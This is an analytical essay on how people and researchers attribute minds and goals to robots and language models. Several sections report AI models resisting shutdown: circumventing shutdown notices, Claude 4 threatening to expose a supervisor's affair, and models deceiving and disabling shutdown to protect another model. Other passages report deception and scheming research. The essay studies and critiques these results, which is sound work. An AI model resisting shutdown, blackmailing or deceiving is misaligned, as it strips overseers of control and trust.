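Researchers have used surveys to find out whether people agree in how they describe robots and chatbots. Judges have rules for deciding whether a company intended a crime, but there are no comparable rules for a robot that reaches for a cup or a chatbot that apologises, so people describe these machines however they see fit.

### One robot, two explanations

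In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* (2019), Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues showed 106 Italians 34 scenarios about the humanoid robot iCub. Each scenario had three photographs of the robot grasping, pointing at or looking at something, with two explanations of its behaviour underneath. One explanation was mechanical, such as calibration or a malfunction, and the other was a mental state, such as desire or curiosity. Participants moved a slider toward the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

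The average answer was 41, so participants leaned slightly toward the mechanical explanations, but the averages for single scenarios ranged from 10 to 78. In one scenario the average was almost exactly 50, with a standard deviation of 42. The highest possible standard deviation on this scale is about 50, which occurs when half of the participants push the slider all the way to one end and half to the other. So most participants had clearly chosen one of the two explanations, but they disagreed about which.

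Participants tended to use both kinds of explanation, so they did not split sharply into two camps. Of the 89 who were completely unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it, but the averages of these two groups were not very far apart, at 34 and 58. The published means and standard deviations imply that about 14% of the variation in answers came from the scenario and about 11% from some people's general preference for one kind of explanation. The other three quarters came from how a particular person answered a particular scenario, and some of that must be chance.

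On these figures, the answers of two participants picked at random would correlate at only about 0.15. For Malle and Knobe's participants, who rated how intentional human acts were, the correlation was 0.64. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder robots are to judge, because some human acts are easy to classify, whereas Marchesi and colleagues tried to write two equally plausible explanations for every scenario. They couldn't use the same questionnaire about a person as a check, because "calibration of motors" is a very odd explanation of human behaviour. When they tried a version with a human actor, participants found the task strange and the actor robotic.

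They also report an internal consistency of 0.83, which means that the 34 scenarios together give a fairly stable score for each person. This doesn't measure agreement between people, and it would be just as high if their scores differed much more.

Before the survey, 14 volunteers with philosophy degrees rated the survey's explanations from 0 (totally mechanistic) to 10 (totally mentalistic), without knowing that they were about a robot. The mental explanations averaged 8.2, as intended, but the mechanical ones averaged 4.3, close to the middle. The researchers rewrote 15 of the 35 pairs they had at that stage. If philosophy graduates couldn't always tell that an explanation was supposed to be mechanical, some participants who moved the slider toward a mechanical explanation may not have meant to deny that the robot had a mind.

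People can also give the same answer with different levels of confidence. Marchesi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants explained actions by a person and a humanoid robot, such as baking a fantastic cake or burning it. Participants rated the two very similarly but were less confident about the robot.

*The Intentional Stance Test-2*, a later development of the questionnaire, cites studies in which people who attributed mental states to robots trusted them more, so differences in attribution may affect how people use a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews work by Nicolas Spatola and others that separates attributing thought to a robot from attributing emotion to it. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs (that objects or places have life or spirit) attributed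 more thought to robots but not more emotion. Among Western participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs attributed more emotion but not more thought. Two people could therefore get the same score for treating a robot as human-like even if one mainly attributes thought to it and the other emotion.

### Chatbots

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent language, which until recently came almost entirely from people. In an early survey, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) questioned a representative sample of Americans. A majority attributed some capacity for experience to ChatGPT, and frequent users attributed more, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). *LLMorphism* (2026) cites further studies from 2024 to 2026 in which users attributed mental states to LLMs.

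A majority for "some" experience shows only weak agreement, because it can include both a person who is convinced that ChatGPT has feelings and another who merely won't rule it out. The second person's view may be closer to that of the people who said no. The figure also doesn't measure whether people think ChatGPT has goals. Freire and colleagues distinguish capacities for agency, such as planning and self-control, from capacities for experience, such as feeling pain. The link with frequent use is hard to interpret, because using a chatbot may lead people to see a mind in it, or people who see a mind in it may enjoy using it more.

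Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* describes a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which people answered a questionnaire after an experiment with LLM chatbots. Some regarded the chatbot as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle stress that people can differ in this way even if they share a language and a culture.

How people introduce an LLM can change these answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), some participants watched short videos about LLMs, less than five minutes in total, before rating LLMs on 40 mental capacities. Others rated them without watching a video. Presenting LLMs as companions changed which capacities people attributed to the same models. But those who watched a video were asked to base their ratings on their earlier experience "and what you learned in the video", so some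 of them may have been repeating what they had heard in the video without having changed their minds. Asking them again a month later, without mentioning the video, would help show whether their views had changed.

People's stated beliefs may also be a poor guide to how they treat a chatbot. Macrine (2026) argues that people respond to fluent language as a sign of agency, even when they know that no mind produced it, because throughout human evolution only living, vulnerable creatures communicated fluently. This is a hypothesis, not a survey result, but it could be tested by checking whether people's responses depend on how a system communicates and not on what they believe about it. If Macrine is right, someone who ticks "no mind" in a questionnaire might still apologise to a chatbot for a late reply, and two people who disagree in a survey might treat the chatbot the same way.

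It is hard to say whether experts agree with the public. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a "received view among scientists" that people's tendency to see human traits in things undermines behavioural evidence that LLMs are sentient. That description summarises the scientific literature rather than a survey of scientists. Freire and colleagues observe that experts also use intentional language about AI systems, and so sometimes assume the understanding or agency that is in dispute. An engineer could hold the received view and still tell a colleague that the model "thought" the file was empty.

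The robot survey compared participants by their familiarity with robots, but only 17 had some familiarity. Those 17 averaged 37, and the others averaged 41.5. Marchesi and colleagues found no significant effect, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be zero or as much as 12 points. To compare experts with the public properly, researchers would have to ask both groups the same question about the same system.

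### Verbs in the news

Jeanine Aune, Matthew Baker, Jo Mackiewicz and Jordan Smith counted words that journalists had chosen for themselves, rather than giving people a questionnaire with words to accept or reject. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) reports that they searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "learns", "means" and "knows", used with "AI" or "ChatGPT". They were surprised to find few. The most common mental verb was "needs" with "AI" (661 times) and "knows" with "ChatGPT" (32 times). The researchers suggest that Associated Press guidance, which discourages journalists from attributing emotions to AI models, may have contributed to the low counts.

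The phrase "AI needs" appears only once in every 30 million words, but most of those words are about other subjects, such as football, elections and the weather. A better measure would be the share of sentences about AI that use a mental verb. The count also leaves out sentences that attribute a mind in other ways, such as "the chatbot refused" or "the model lied to its user".

But many of the 661 cases don't attribute a mind. "AI needs large amounts of data" is like "the car needs gas", and "AI needs to be trained" means that people ought to train it. "AI needs to understand the real world" comes closer to describing AI as a person. Aune concludes that such language lies on a spectrum. Readers have to decide where on it attribution begins, so two readers could get different totals from the same 661 cases.

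Mackiewicz and Aune think mental verbs can mislead readers, because AI systems have no beliefs or desires. Their count doesn't depend on this view, so someone who thought AI systems did have beliefs could accept every number and conclude that journalists were too cautious.

### What researchers assume

In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, criticizes many papers for assuming that LLMs have general human-like traits, such as morality or an understanding of language, or for concluding that they do on poor grounds.

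To find out how common this is, he collected papers published between mid-2024 and mid-2026 through the search engine Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, and used the language model GPT-5.2 to filter them. The Decoder's *Microsoft researcher builds a working neural network out of goats* gives the results for the 315 papers:

| Finding | Share | Approximate number of papers |
|---|---|---|
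| Assumed human-like traits at the outset | 57% of 315 | 180 |
| Concluded that LLMs have such traits | 36% of 315 | 113 |
| Made the traits their subject and concluded in favour of them | 77% of 47 | 36 |

Papers in linguistics and psychology attributed such traits most often, and papers in biology least often.

The 57% depends on what counts as an assumption. Commenters on the discussion site Hacker News quoted an instruction from de Wynter's prompt for the model that judged the papers. Under that instruction, a paper that asks whether LLMs have such a property counts as assuming it, and the example given is "Do LLMs present empathy". One commenter replied that asking people whether they can play the guitar doesn't assume that they can. Another pointed out that the question about empathy can be answered no as well as yes, as a scientific question should allow.

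They are right about the rule, but it probably doesn't account for the whole result. If it affected only the 47 papers that studied the traits, and all 47 would otherwise have counted as making no assumption, about 133 papers, or 42% of the total, would still count as making one. It is unclear how many of those assumed anything, since an author who writes that a model "understands" an instruction may only mean that it follows it. De Wynter could check this by having two people independently code a sample of the papers and calculating their agreement (kappa).

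The 77% is weaker evidence of a problem. It might be high because researchers find what they assume, because journals prefer positive results, or because LLMs do have some of the traits as the papers define them. The second row of the table is more worrying because, if it includes the 36 papers in the third, roughly 77 papers concluded that LLMs have human-like traits without making those traits their subject.

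### Goats that compute

De Wynter also makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting papers, using Age of Empires II, a strategy game whose players can design their own maps. In *A Perceptron in Age of Empires II*, he uses the map editor to build logic gates in which goats carry the signals. A goat on a strip of grass stands for 0, and a goat on a bridge stands for 1. One of his gates is a NAND gate, which gives 0 only if both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any logical function from NAND gates, and de Wynter proves that an idealised version of the game could carry out any computation that a computer can.

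He then built a perceptron, a very simple neural network, with two inputs and two weights. It compares each input with its weight and outputs 1 only if both match. When both weights are 1, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes logical AND. He also designed a circuit that compares the perceptron's output with the right answer and returns new weights, so that the goats can learn the function.

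His argument from the goats to LLMs is roughly this:

1. Anything that can carry out every computation could, in principle, run an LLM. This includes the game, a large enough Lego set, or the 667,000 people The Decoder counts in Greater Boston if they texted one another the steps.
2. Each of these would give the same responses to the same prompts.
3. But people wouldn't see empathy or fear in a maze of goats, or in Boston.
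4. So the human-like traits that people see in an LLM depend partly on how it is presented, and researchers who don't define what they are measuring may be measuring the presentation.

The first two steps are sound. The third is plausible, but the goats don't demonstrate it, because a perceptron that computes the AND function doesn't answer questions. Researchers could test that step by showing people the same answers in a chat window and on paper slips that arrive once a day from a room of clerks. The experiment with videos about companions supports the conclusion more directly, because it changed the presentation without changing the model.

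De Wynter takes no position on whether LLMs have human-like traits, though some readers may take the goats as proof that they don't. In a comment on Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* (2026), a reader argued that if a program is conscious, it should be conscious on any machine that runs it, however slowly. The same reasoning applies to goals. If the goats were running Dennett's chess program, a spectator who followed every goat might need years to work out a single move. An observer who took the intentional stance could predict the program's play as well as on a laptop, because the moves would be the same.

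What a system is made of doesn't determine which description best predicts its behavior. People would be reluctant to say that the goats want to win, but how a system is presented affects that reluctance as much as it affects their readiness to say the same of a chatbot.

### Is it circular to assume a trait?

De Wynter also argues that researchers learn nothing from an experiment if they begin by assuming that a system has or lacks a trait. If the experiment supports the assumption, the argument is circular. If it doesn't, nobody can tell whether the assumption was false or the experiment was bad.

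This criticism is fair when a researcher assumes that a chatbot has empathy, observes that it writes kind messages, and concludes that it has empathy. She had decided in advance to count kind messages as empathy, so the experiment couldn't have shown her assumption to be wrong. But an experiment can start from a hypothesis and still test it. Suppose a travel chatbot always recommends the train ticket at the top of a list, which so far has also been the cheapest. It may be aiming for the lowest fare, or it may be picking whatever comes first. A researcher can move the cheapest ticket to the bottom, much as Ann and Ben moved the lamp. If she supposes that the chatbot aims for the lowest fare, she predicts that it will choose the bottom ticket, and she may turn out to be wrong.

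A failure would leave her with some doubt, because the chatbot might want the lowest fare but misread the prices. Experiments in every science have this difficulty, and she can reduce it by checking separately whether the chatbot can read prices.

De Wynter recommends that researchers start from a "null" assumption that an LLM is just one of many possible ways to carry out a computation. They should state what they will measure, and report that under condition X the model produced output Y. He also adapts Morgan's canon, a nineteenth-century rule for research on animals, so that researchers should not explain a machine's behaviour by higher mental processes if a simpler explanation works.

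Stating the measurement in advance would prevent the mistake about empathy. But a researcher can't predict what a system will do under a new condition from a record of its outputs alone. She needs a general description, and "it picks the lowest fare" may cover new lists of tickets better than anything in the record. She also can't use Morgan's canon to decide which description is simpler, so two researchers who disagree about whether it is simpler to describe a system as an agent or as a device can both claim to follow it.

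### Could most people be wrong?

A large majority of people could say that a chatbot is an agent and still be mistaken, unless agency depends on how people attribute it. Timaite and Castelle hold that it does, and that agency isn't a property of a system. In their view, people confer it on one another and on machines through social interaction, and it can vary with the observer and the setting. They draw partly on research into languages such as Samoan, whose grammar can show whether a speaker regards somebody as the active party in an event. If they are right, a good survey of attributions measures agency directly, and there is no separate fact about agency that respondents could get wrong.

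The evidence doesn't require this conclusion. People can disagree about whether a chatbot is an agent, or mark agency differently in their grammar, even if some of them are right, as List believes. Timaite and Castelle's approach is more convincing about responsibility. They point out that a company may benefit if the public sees its AI model as an agent, because people may then blame the model for harm instead of the company. A survey can test whether people do shift blame in this way.

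Surveys can also show who attributes what to a machine and how much a change of wording or a short video alters the answers. They can't show whether the attributions are warranted unless researchers have an independent way to check them. Nobody could check the attributions in Marchesi and colleagues' survey, because the scenarios were fictional and the researchers had edited the photographs in ten of them. A working robot would make a better test. After participants had explained why it reached for a cup, the researchers could ask what it would do if somebody moved the cup behind a box. They could then move the cup and see whose explanation had led to the right prediction.

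## Tests of whether AI models have stable goals and beliefs

Researchers have tested language models by changing the situation and checking a prediction, much as one could test the robot with the cup. But what "the model" refers to is much less obvious than which robot is reaching for the cup.

### Weights, conversation or character

Training a language model produces billions of numbers, called weights. The same weights generate replies in many conversations at once, and one conversation normally doesn't affect the others. In each conversation the model writes as some character, usually a helpful assistant. When a user says "it wants to help me", the agent could be the weights, this one conversation or the assistant character.

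Whether an observer attributes a goal to the character or to the model's weights affects what the observer can predict. Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot to play a burglar planning to rob a museum. An observer who assumes that the burglar wants the paintings can predict the burglar's next line fairly well. That assumption doesn't help predict what the same weights will produce for a customer who needs a wedding speech.

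Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, looked at what models believe about themselves. When they told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity without using something close to a trick or giving it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They also gave Gemini roles from a published set of honesty tests, such as a secret service agent who is hiding a possible security breach from the President. When they told it that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini.

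Smith and colleagues think that the first instruction changed what Gemini believed and that the honesty tests only gave it a role to play. If so, the belief "I am Qwen" is specific to one conversation. An observer who attributed beliefs to the weights would have to say that Gemini believes it is Qwen in one conversation and that it doesn't in the next.

Philosophers have proposed different grounds for attributing beliefs and desires to AI models. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, start from interpretationism, the kind of view Dennett and Davidson held. On this approach, someone who says that ChatGPT wants to be helpful must show that this explains its replies better than a rival description, such as that it produces likely continuations of a text. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers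 to also look for beliefs and desires in a system's internal workings. His ideal is a log of what an AI system believes and wants at each moment.

Neither approach settles which candidate is the agent. Researchers who look inside a model mostly read its activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing a particular text. So they are studying one conversation, even when they describe the result as a fact about the model.

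### Ability and effort

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be using it. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with tasks such as building a tall tower from blocks. They first give the model the parts of the job one at a time, such as measuring blocks, and use the results to estimate how well it could do the whole job if it used its abilities fully. In simplified form, the score is

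goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose random choices would produce a tower of 40 centimetres, the model's abilities would allow 100, and it builds one of 76. Its score is (76 − 40) / (100 − 40), or 0.6. A weaker model that can build only to 70 centimetres, and does so, scores 1, although its tower is lower.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that were available by early 2025. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its raw performance on them. Most models scored below 1, and encouraging them in the prompt changed their scores only moderately.

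The candidate goal in these tests comes from the prompt. A model that scores 1 is working hard at the task it was given, but this doesn't show that it has any goal of its own or would keep this one in another conversation. A low score may have a cause other than lack of effort, because the whole task may require an ability that none of its parts does, such as keeping track of twenty measurements while stacking.

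### A useless key

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave a language model a task closer to the mouse and the cheese. They used GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It received a grid as text, with walls, its own position and a goal square marked, and chose one step at a time. The researchers fixed most of the framing assumptions in advance. An action is one of four moves, the goal is the marked square, and the text shows the whole grid, so missing information about the layout can't explain a bad move.

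The model made the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 by 15 grids. It was always right on open grids, but only two times in three in the densest mazes. Simpler explanations, such as a habit of moving right, could also explain these figures, so Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated and transposed the grids and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which counts against any fixed drift, as moving the lamp did for Ben.

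They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of all moves were the best available, and of the rest, 75% went toward the key. In a third set of grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed over a useless key. The model picked it up 67.3% of the time.

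Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model makes detours to pick up keys because the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association from training, where a key in a game usually means progress. On this account, the model has a second, weaker goal. A false belief that it will need a key would explain the detours equally well. The prompt described what keys and doors do, and picking up a key is sensible for a model that expects to need one. Researchers could test which explanation is right by stating in the prompt that the grid contains no door, or by replacing the key with a spoon. If the model stops making detours once it knows there is no door, its only goal was to reach the goal square.

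The useless key may not have hurt the model's performance much. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of the two-route runs with the key and 75.5% of those without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily produce a four-point difference.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Nobody gives the model a goal in the experiments of Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). They presented models with pairs of outcomes, asked which was preferable, and looked for a single scale of value that would account for all the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and

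P(the model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns the gap into a probability by means of the bell curve. If x averages 2, y averages 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. No such scale can fit a model that firmly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models gave answers that fitted a scale better, and, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) recounts, Mazeika and colleagues argued that coherent value systems emerge in models as they grow.

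Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined related tests, which compare a model's answers with the values of different cultures. When they changed the presentation of the questions but not the content, the models' apparent values shifted considerably. A model that resembled a culture on one set of issues also often failed to resemble it on others. Both studies used models available by early 2025.

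Both results can be right, because Mazeika and colleagues measured whether answers agree with one another when the researcher always asks in the same way, while Khan and colleagues measured whether answers stay the same when the way of asking changes. Each person's score on the iCub questionnaire was also stable, but that didn't show whether it would change with different wording.

A fitted scale can also reflect a habit instead of a preference. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first, researchers can cancel the bias by asking again in the opposite order. But if it tends to pick the longer option, or the one with the larger number in it, swapping the order won't help, and the habit will look like a consistent preference for certain outcomes. A forced choice also makes a model rank two outcomes that it might call equal if it could. Adding "neither" as an option changes the menu,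 as the second apple did for Sen's guest, and someone has to decide whether the two menus are versions of the same question.

*Mind the Gap* describes researchers moving from surveys to observing what models choose in detailed scenarios. This makes the attribution easier to refute. If the fitted scale shows that a model values a traveller's time above money, the model should book the faster train when a user leaves the decision to it.

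### The shutdown notice

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, asked models to solve a series of maths problems on a computer. The model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the machine down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got around the shutdown and went on to answer more questions.

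*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) gives the main results for thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When they were instructed to allow shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was instructed that shutdown should take priority over everything else.

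Some journalists described this as a wish to live, as in Landymore's headline *Research Paper Finds That Top AI Systems Are Developing a "Survival Drive"*. They had some basis for it. ARY News' *Palisade Research reveals AI models have their own survival drive* reports that Palisade offered "survival behavior" as one possible explanation, alongside ambiguous instructions and the last stages of training. It also reports that models resisted most when told they would never run again.

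Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, thought that the models might just be unsure which instruction to obey. A user had asked them to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would make this impossible. The two researchers built a similar environment and varied it in ways that should separate the explanations:

| Change | If the model wants to survive | If it wants to finish the task | If it obeys whichever instruction ranks highest |
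|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that allowing shutdown outranks every other instruction | Resists | Resists | Complies |
| Also state that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | Resists more | Resists as before | Complies |
| Keep the original instructions, but send the notice only after the task is done | Resists | Complies | Complies |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from the first half of 2025, complied in all 1,000 runs of each version. So did o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

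The two teams also used different criteria for noncompliance. Palisade counted only successful interference with the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediately running the command, including attempts to save the answers first. By this stricter standard, Gemini complied only 7% of the time without a warning about the notice, and 84% of the time when the prompt told it to accept shutdown. The first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time.

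Gemini's written reasoning suggested another explanation, that it may have treated the notice as part of the challenge. Its reasoning raised this possibility in a third of the runs in which it received no warning and didn't comply, and in 89% of the rarer runs in which it didn't comply despite a warning. Similarly, a person in an escape room who is told that taking the key will end the game might look for a way around the rule without particularly fearing the end of the game.

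Palisade largely agreed. It replied that it had never claimed a general wish to survive explained the behaviour, and that it too thought something like a drive to complete the task was responsible. It added that the instruction about priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model it tested, as Grok 4's 2% shows. It also argued, as it does again in its plans for 2026, that most behavioural experiments show only that a model can act in a certain way under certain conditions, and reveal little about when or why it does.

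Other critics thought the clarified prompt proved less than it seemed to. A model may work out that it can't finish a task after shutdown and still give more weight to a clear order. Its obedience then shows that the consideration was weaker than the order, not that it was absent. The table allows for this, since a weak wish to finish, or even to survive, would also give way to a clear instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, and claim only that this environment is too sensitive to wording to reveal one.

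The correction has held up so far, though on a small scale. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot in December 2025 repeated the experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, but in none of another 100 with the clarified prompts. Zero cases in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Thorstad concludes only that the original study shows some models resist shutdown in some situations. The task was harmless, most of the resistance after clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models, and better instructions nearly eliminated that too. He also discusses an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues in which Claude 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose him. Unfinished work can't fully explain such threats, because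 some models made them even when nobody had given them an explicit goal and the replacement model was to have the same aims. The researchers suspected a mixture of causes, including models' doubts about whether the set-up was real.

### Shutdown tests in 2026

Researchers still interpret similar results in opposite ways. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) added the sentence "The most important thing is to fulfill your mission" to its test cases. Every model tested then made risky choices more often, and the paper concludes that strengthening a model's tendency toward self-preservation brings out such behaviour. But a model whose only goal is its mission should respond to this sentence in the same way. *Propensity Inference* (2026) does at least vary goal conflicts and threats to the model separately, by comparing environments with and without each. It finds that both make unauthorised behaviour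 more common.

According to Fortune (2026), researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, a task whose completion would shut down another AI model. They reported that all seven acted to preserve the other model, by means including deception and disabling the shutdown. A wish to survive would lead to this behavior only if the agent with that wish included both models, and models from different companies share neither weights nor a conversation. Other possible explanations, such as a general reluctance to delete things or a guess that the researchers wanted drama, would also need testing.

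The most thorough of the newer experiments is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), which inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software work and recorded how seven models from 2026 responded. It tested each model with six wordings of the request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature.

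Non-compliance was uncommon, at 0.8% on the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 3.6% on the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The rate for Grok 4.6, a later relative of the model responsible for most of the problem behavior in Palisade's experiment, never exceeded 0.4%.

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run the benchmark tests without any way to check who was asking:

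| Model | Non-compliance on Terminal-Bench without a signature check | With one | Stopped for a fake request planted in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |

The signature check works as an intervention because it varies who appears to be asking the model to stop. Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed every signed request and only one of the fakes, so doubt about who was asking explains why it ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned requests better than a determination to go on working does. An observer who saw only the results for unsigned requests would have ranked Fable 5 the second most stubborn of the four models and Gemini the most obedient, although Gemini also stopped for most of the fakes.

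Qwen's behavior is harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of all non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and most of these came from Qwen, which seldom used the check. Since Qwen seldom checked the requests it called suspicious, it may have had some other reason for not complying. It may also just have learned to write that a request looks suspicious. Biyani and colleagues say that the labels they assigned to these stated reasons don't establish why a model acted.

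Other details fit a motive to finish the work better than a motive to survive. In all three sets, non-compliance was lowest when the models were told that the task had been cancelled, as expected if they carry on in order to finish it. After verifying one request, Moonshot's Kimi K3 postponed the shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, it was highest around the middle, and Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9% as the recording went on, so a single motive will not explain the results on both benchmarks.

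Part of the remaining non-compliance may come from the scoring. In the developers' recordings, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses chose "postpone" even though they accepted the request and neither asked for a delay nor mentioned unfinished work. In these cases, "postpone" may have been the wrong word for a decision to stop. The test is also unusual in that a recording need not come from the model under test, so a model may have to abandon "its" work when another model did all of it. If models respond differently when the work is their own, this test could miss the difference.

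### Apes and dogs

In the 1970s several researchers taught sign language to apes. In the most famous anecdote, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". Her admirers took this as a new word for swan. Sceptics replied that she might have been naming the water and the bird separately. Nobody could tell from one occasion who was right, but showing her a swan on dry land would have helped. Herbert Terrace later studied films of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what a teacher had just signed.

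Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. They say the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied on anecdotes and description, and had no strong theory of what they were looking for. An alarming transcript of one conversation is an anecdote, like the story of the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. The shutdown experiments are better in one respect, because researchers can rerun a model a thousand times from exactly the same starting point, which Herbert Terrace couldn't do with the chimpanzee Nim. But if the prompt is ambiguous, rerunning it doesn't remove the ambiguity.

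Smith and colleagues explain what a better experiment requires with the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden once its owner lets it out. The dog may be deceiving her, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining in the same way when she is plainly sceptical, the second explanation looks better, because a deceiver's behaviour depends on what it thinks the other party believes.

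They give three reasons why this kind of inference is harder with a language model. First, both the model's desires and its beliefs are in doubt. With an animal, an observer usually has a good idea of the desire, because food, safety, fighting and mating cover most situations. She can then infer the belief from the action, much as infants who see a jump toward a goal infer an obstacle. Second, a model's beliefs change easily with the prompt. Third, an experimenter who rewrites a prompt may have changed the model's beliefs, started a roleplay, or given it a reason to lie, whereas one who hides a dog's food knows that the dog still wants it.

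The last difficulty is that a chatbot only produces words. If a man says the ice is safe and then walks around the pond, his action shows that he doesn't believe what he said. When a chatbot says one thing and later the opposite, observers have no more reason to take one statement as its belief than the other. Smith and colleagues suggest that programs that carry out tasks on a computer may be easier to interpret, since their actions can contradict their words.

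One of their cases shows how easily a label can be wrong. In a test meant to induce lying, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter, which a scorer would mark as deceptive. But it then explained that it had done so on purpose, to disrupt the user's plan. Someone trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to tell him so. Gemma may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to reply with one letter, or it may have wanted to deceive the user but failed to hide it.

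### Looking inside

Researchers commonly try to read a model's beliefs and goals directly with a probe, a small program that learns to predict some fact from the model's activations. Arghal and colleagues trained one to predict what each square of the grid contains, and treated the resulting map as the model's picture of its surroundings. The map was blurred, but it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average.

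Arghal and colleagues used the map to reinterpret mistakes. If a model turns left when it should turn right, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may represent the goal as being on the left. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map from the probe. They conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

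Behaviour alone can't supply this distinction, but relying on it means trusting the probe. The researchers trained the probe to recover the real grid, so when the map is wrong, either the model represents the goal in the wrong place or the probe's reading of the model is wrong. The 57.9% figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If the map showed what the model believed, the model's moves should also fit the map better than the real grid, but overall they fitted it slightly worse. Arghal and colleagues think this is because they had reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed the three, five or ten most likely positions, the moves fitted the map better than the grid. But allowing more positions makes more moves count as right, whatever the model believes.

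The results also depend on the type of probe. On 11-by-11 grids, a simple linear probe identified 39.1% of the squares correctly, while a small neural network identified 75.7% from the same activations. A researcher who had tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the model has hardly any map. But a very powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. When decoding the model's plans, Arghal and colleagues checked for this by comparing probes of different sizes. The largest did not do best overall, which suggests that the probe wasn't solving the mazes.

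A model can also contain information without using it. To find out whether the model relied on its map, the researchers copied in activations from a run with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they copied all layers at once, and only at the words that described the grid or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it another grid, so the experiment doesn't yet show that the map guides the moves.

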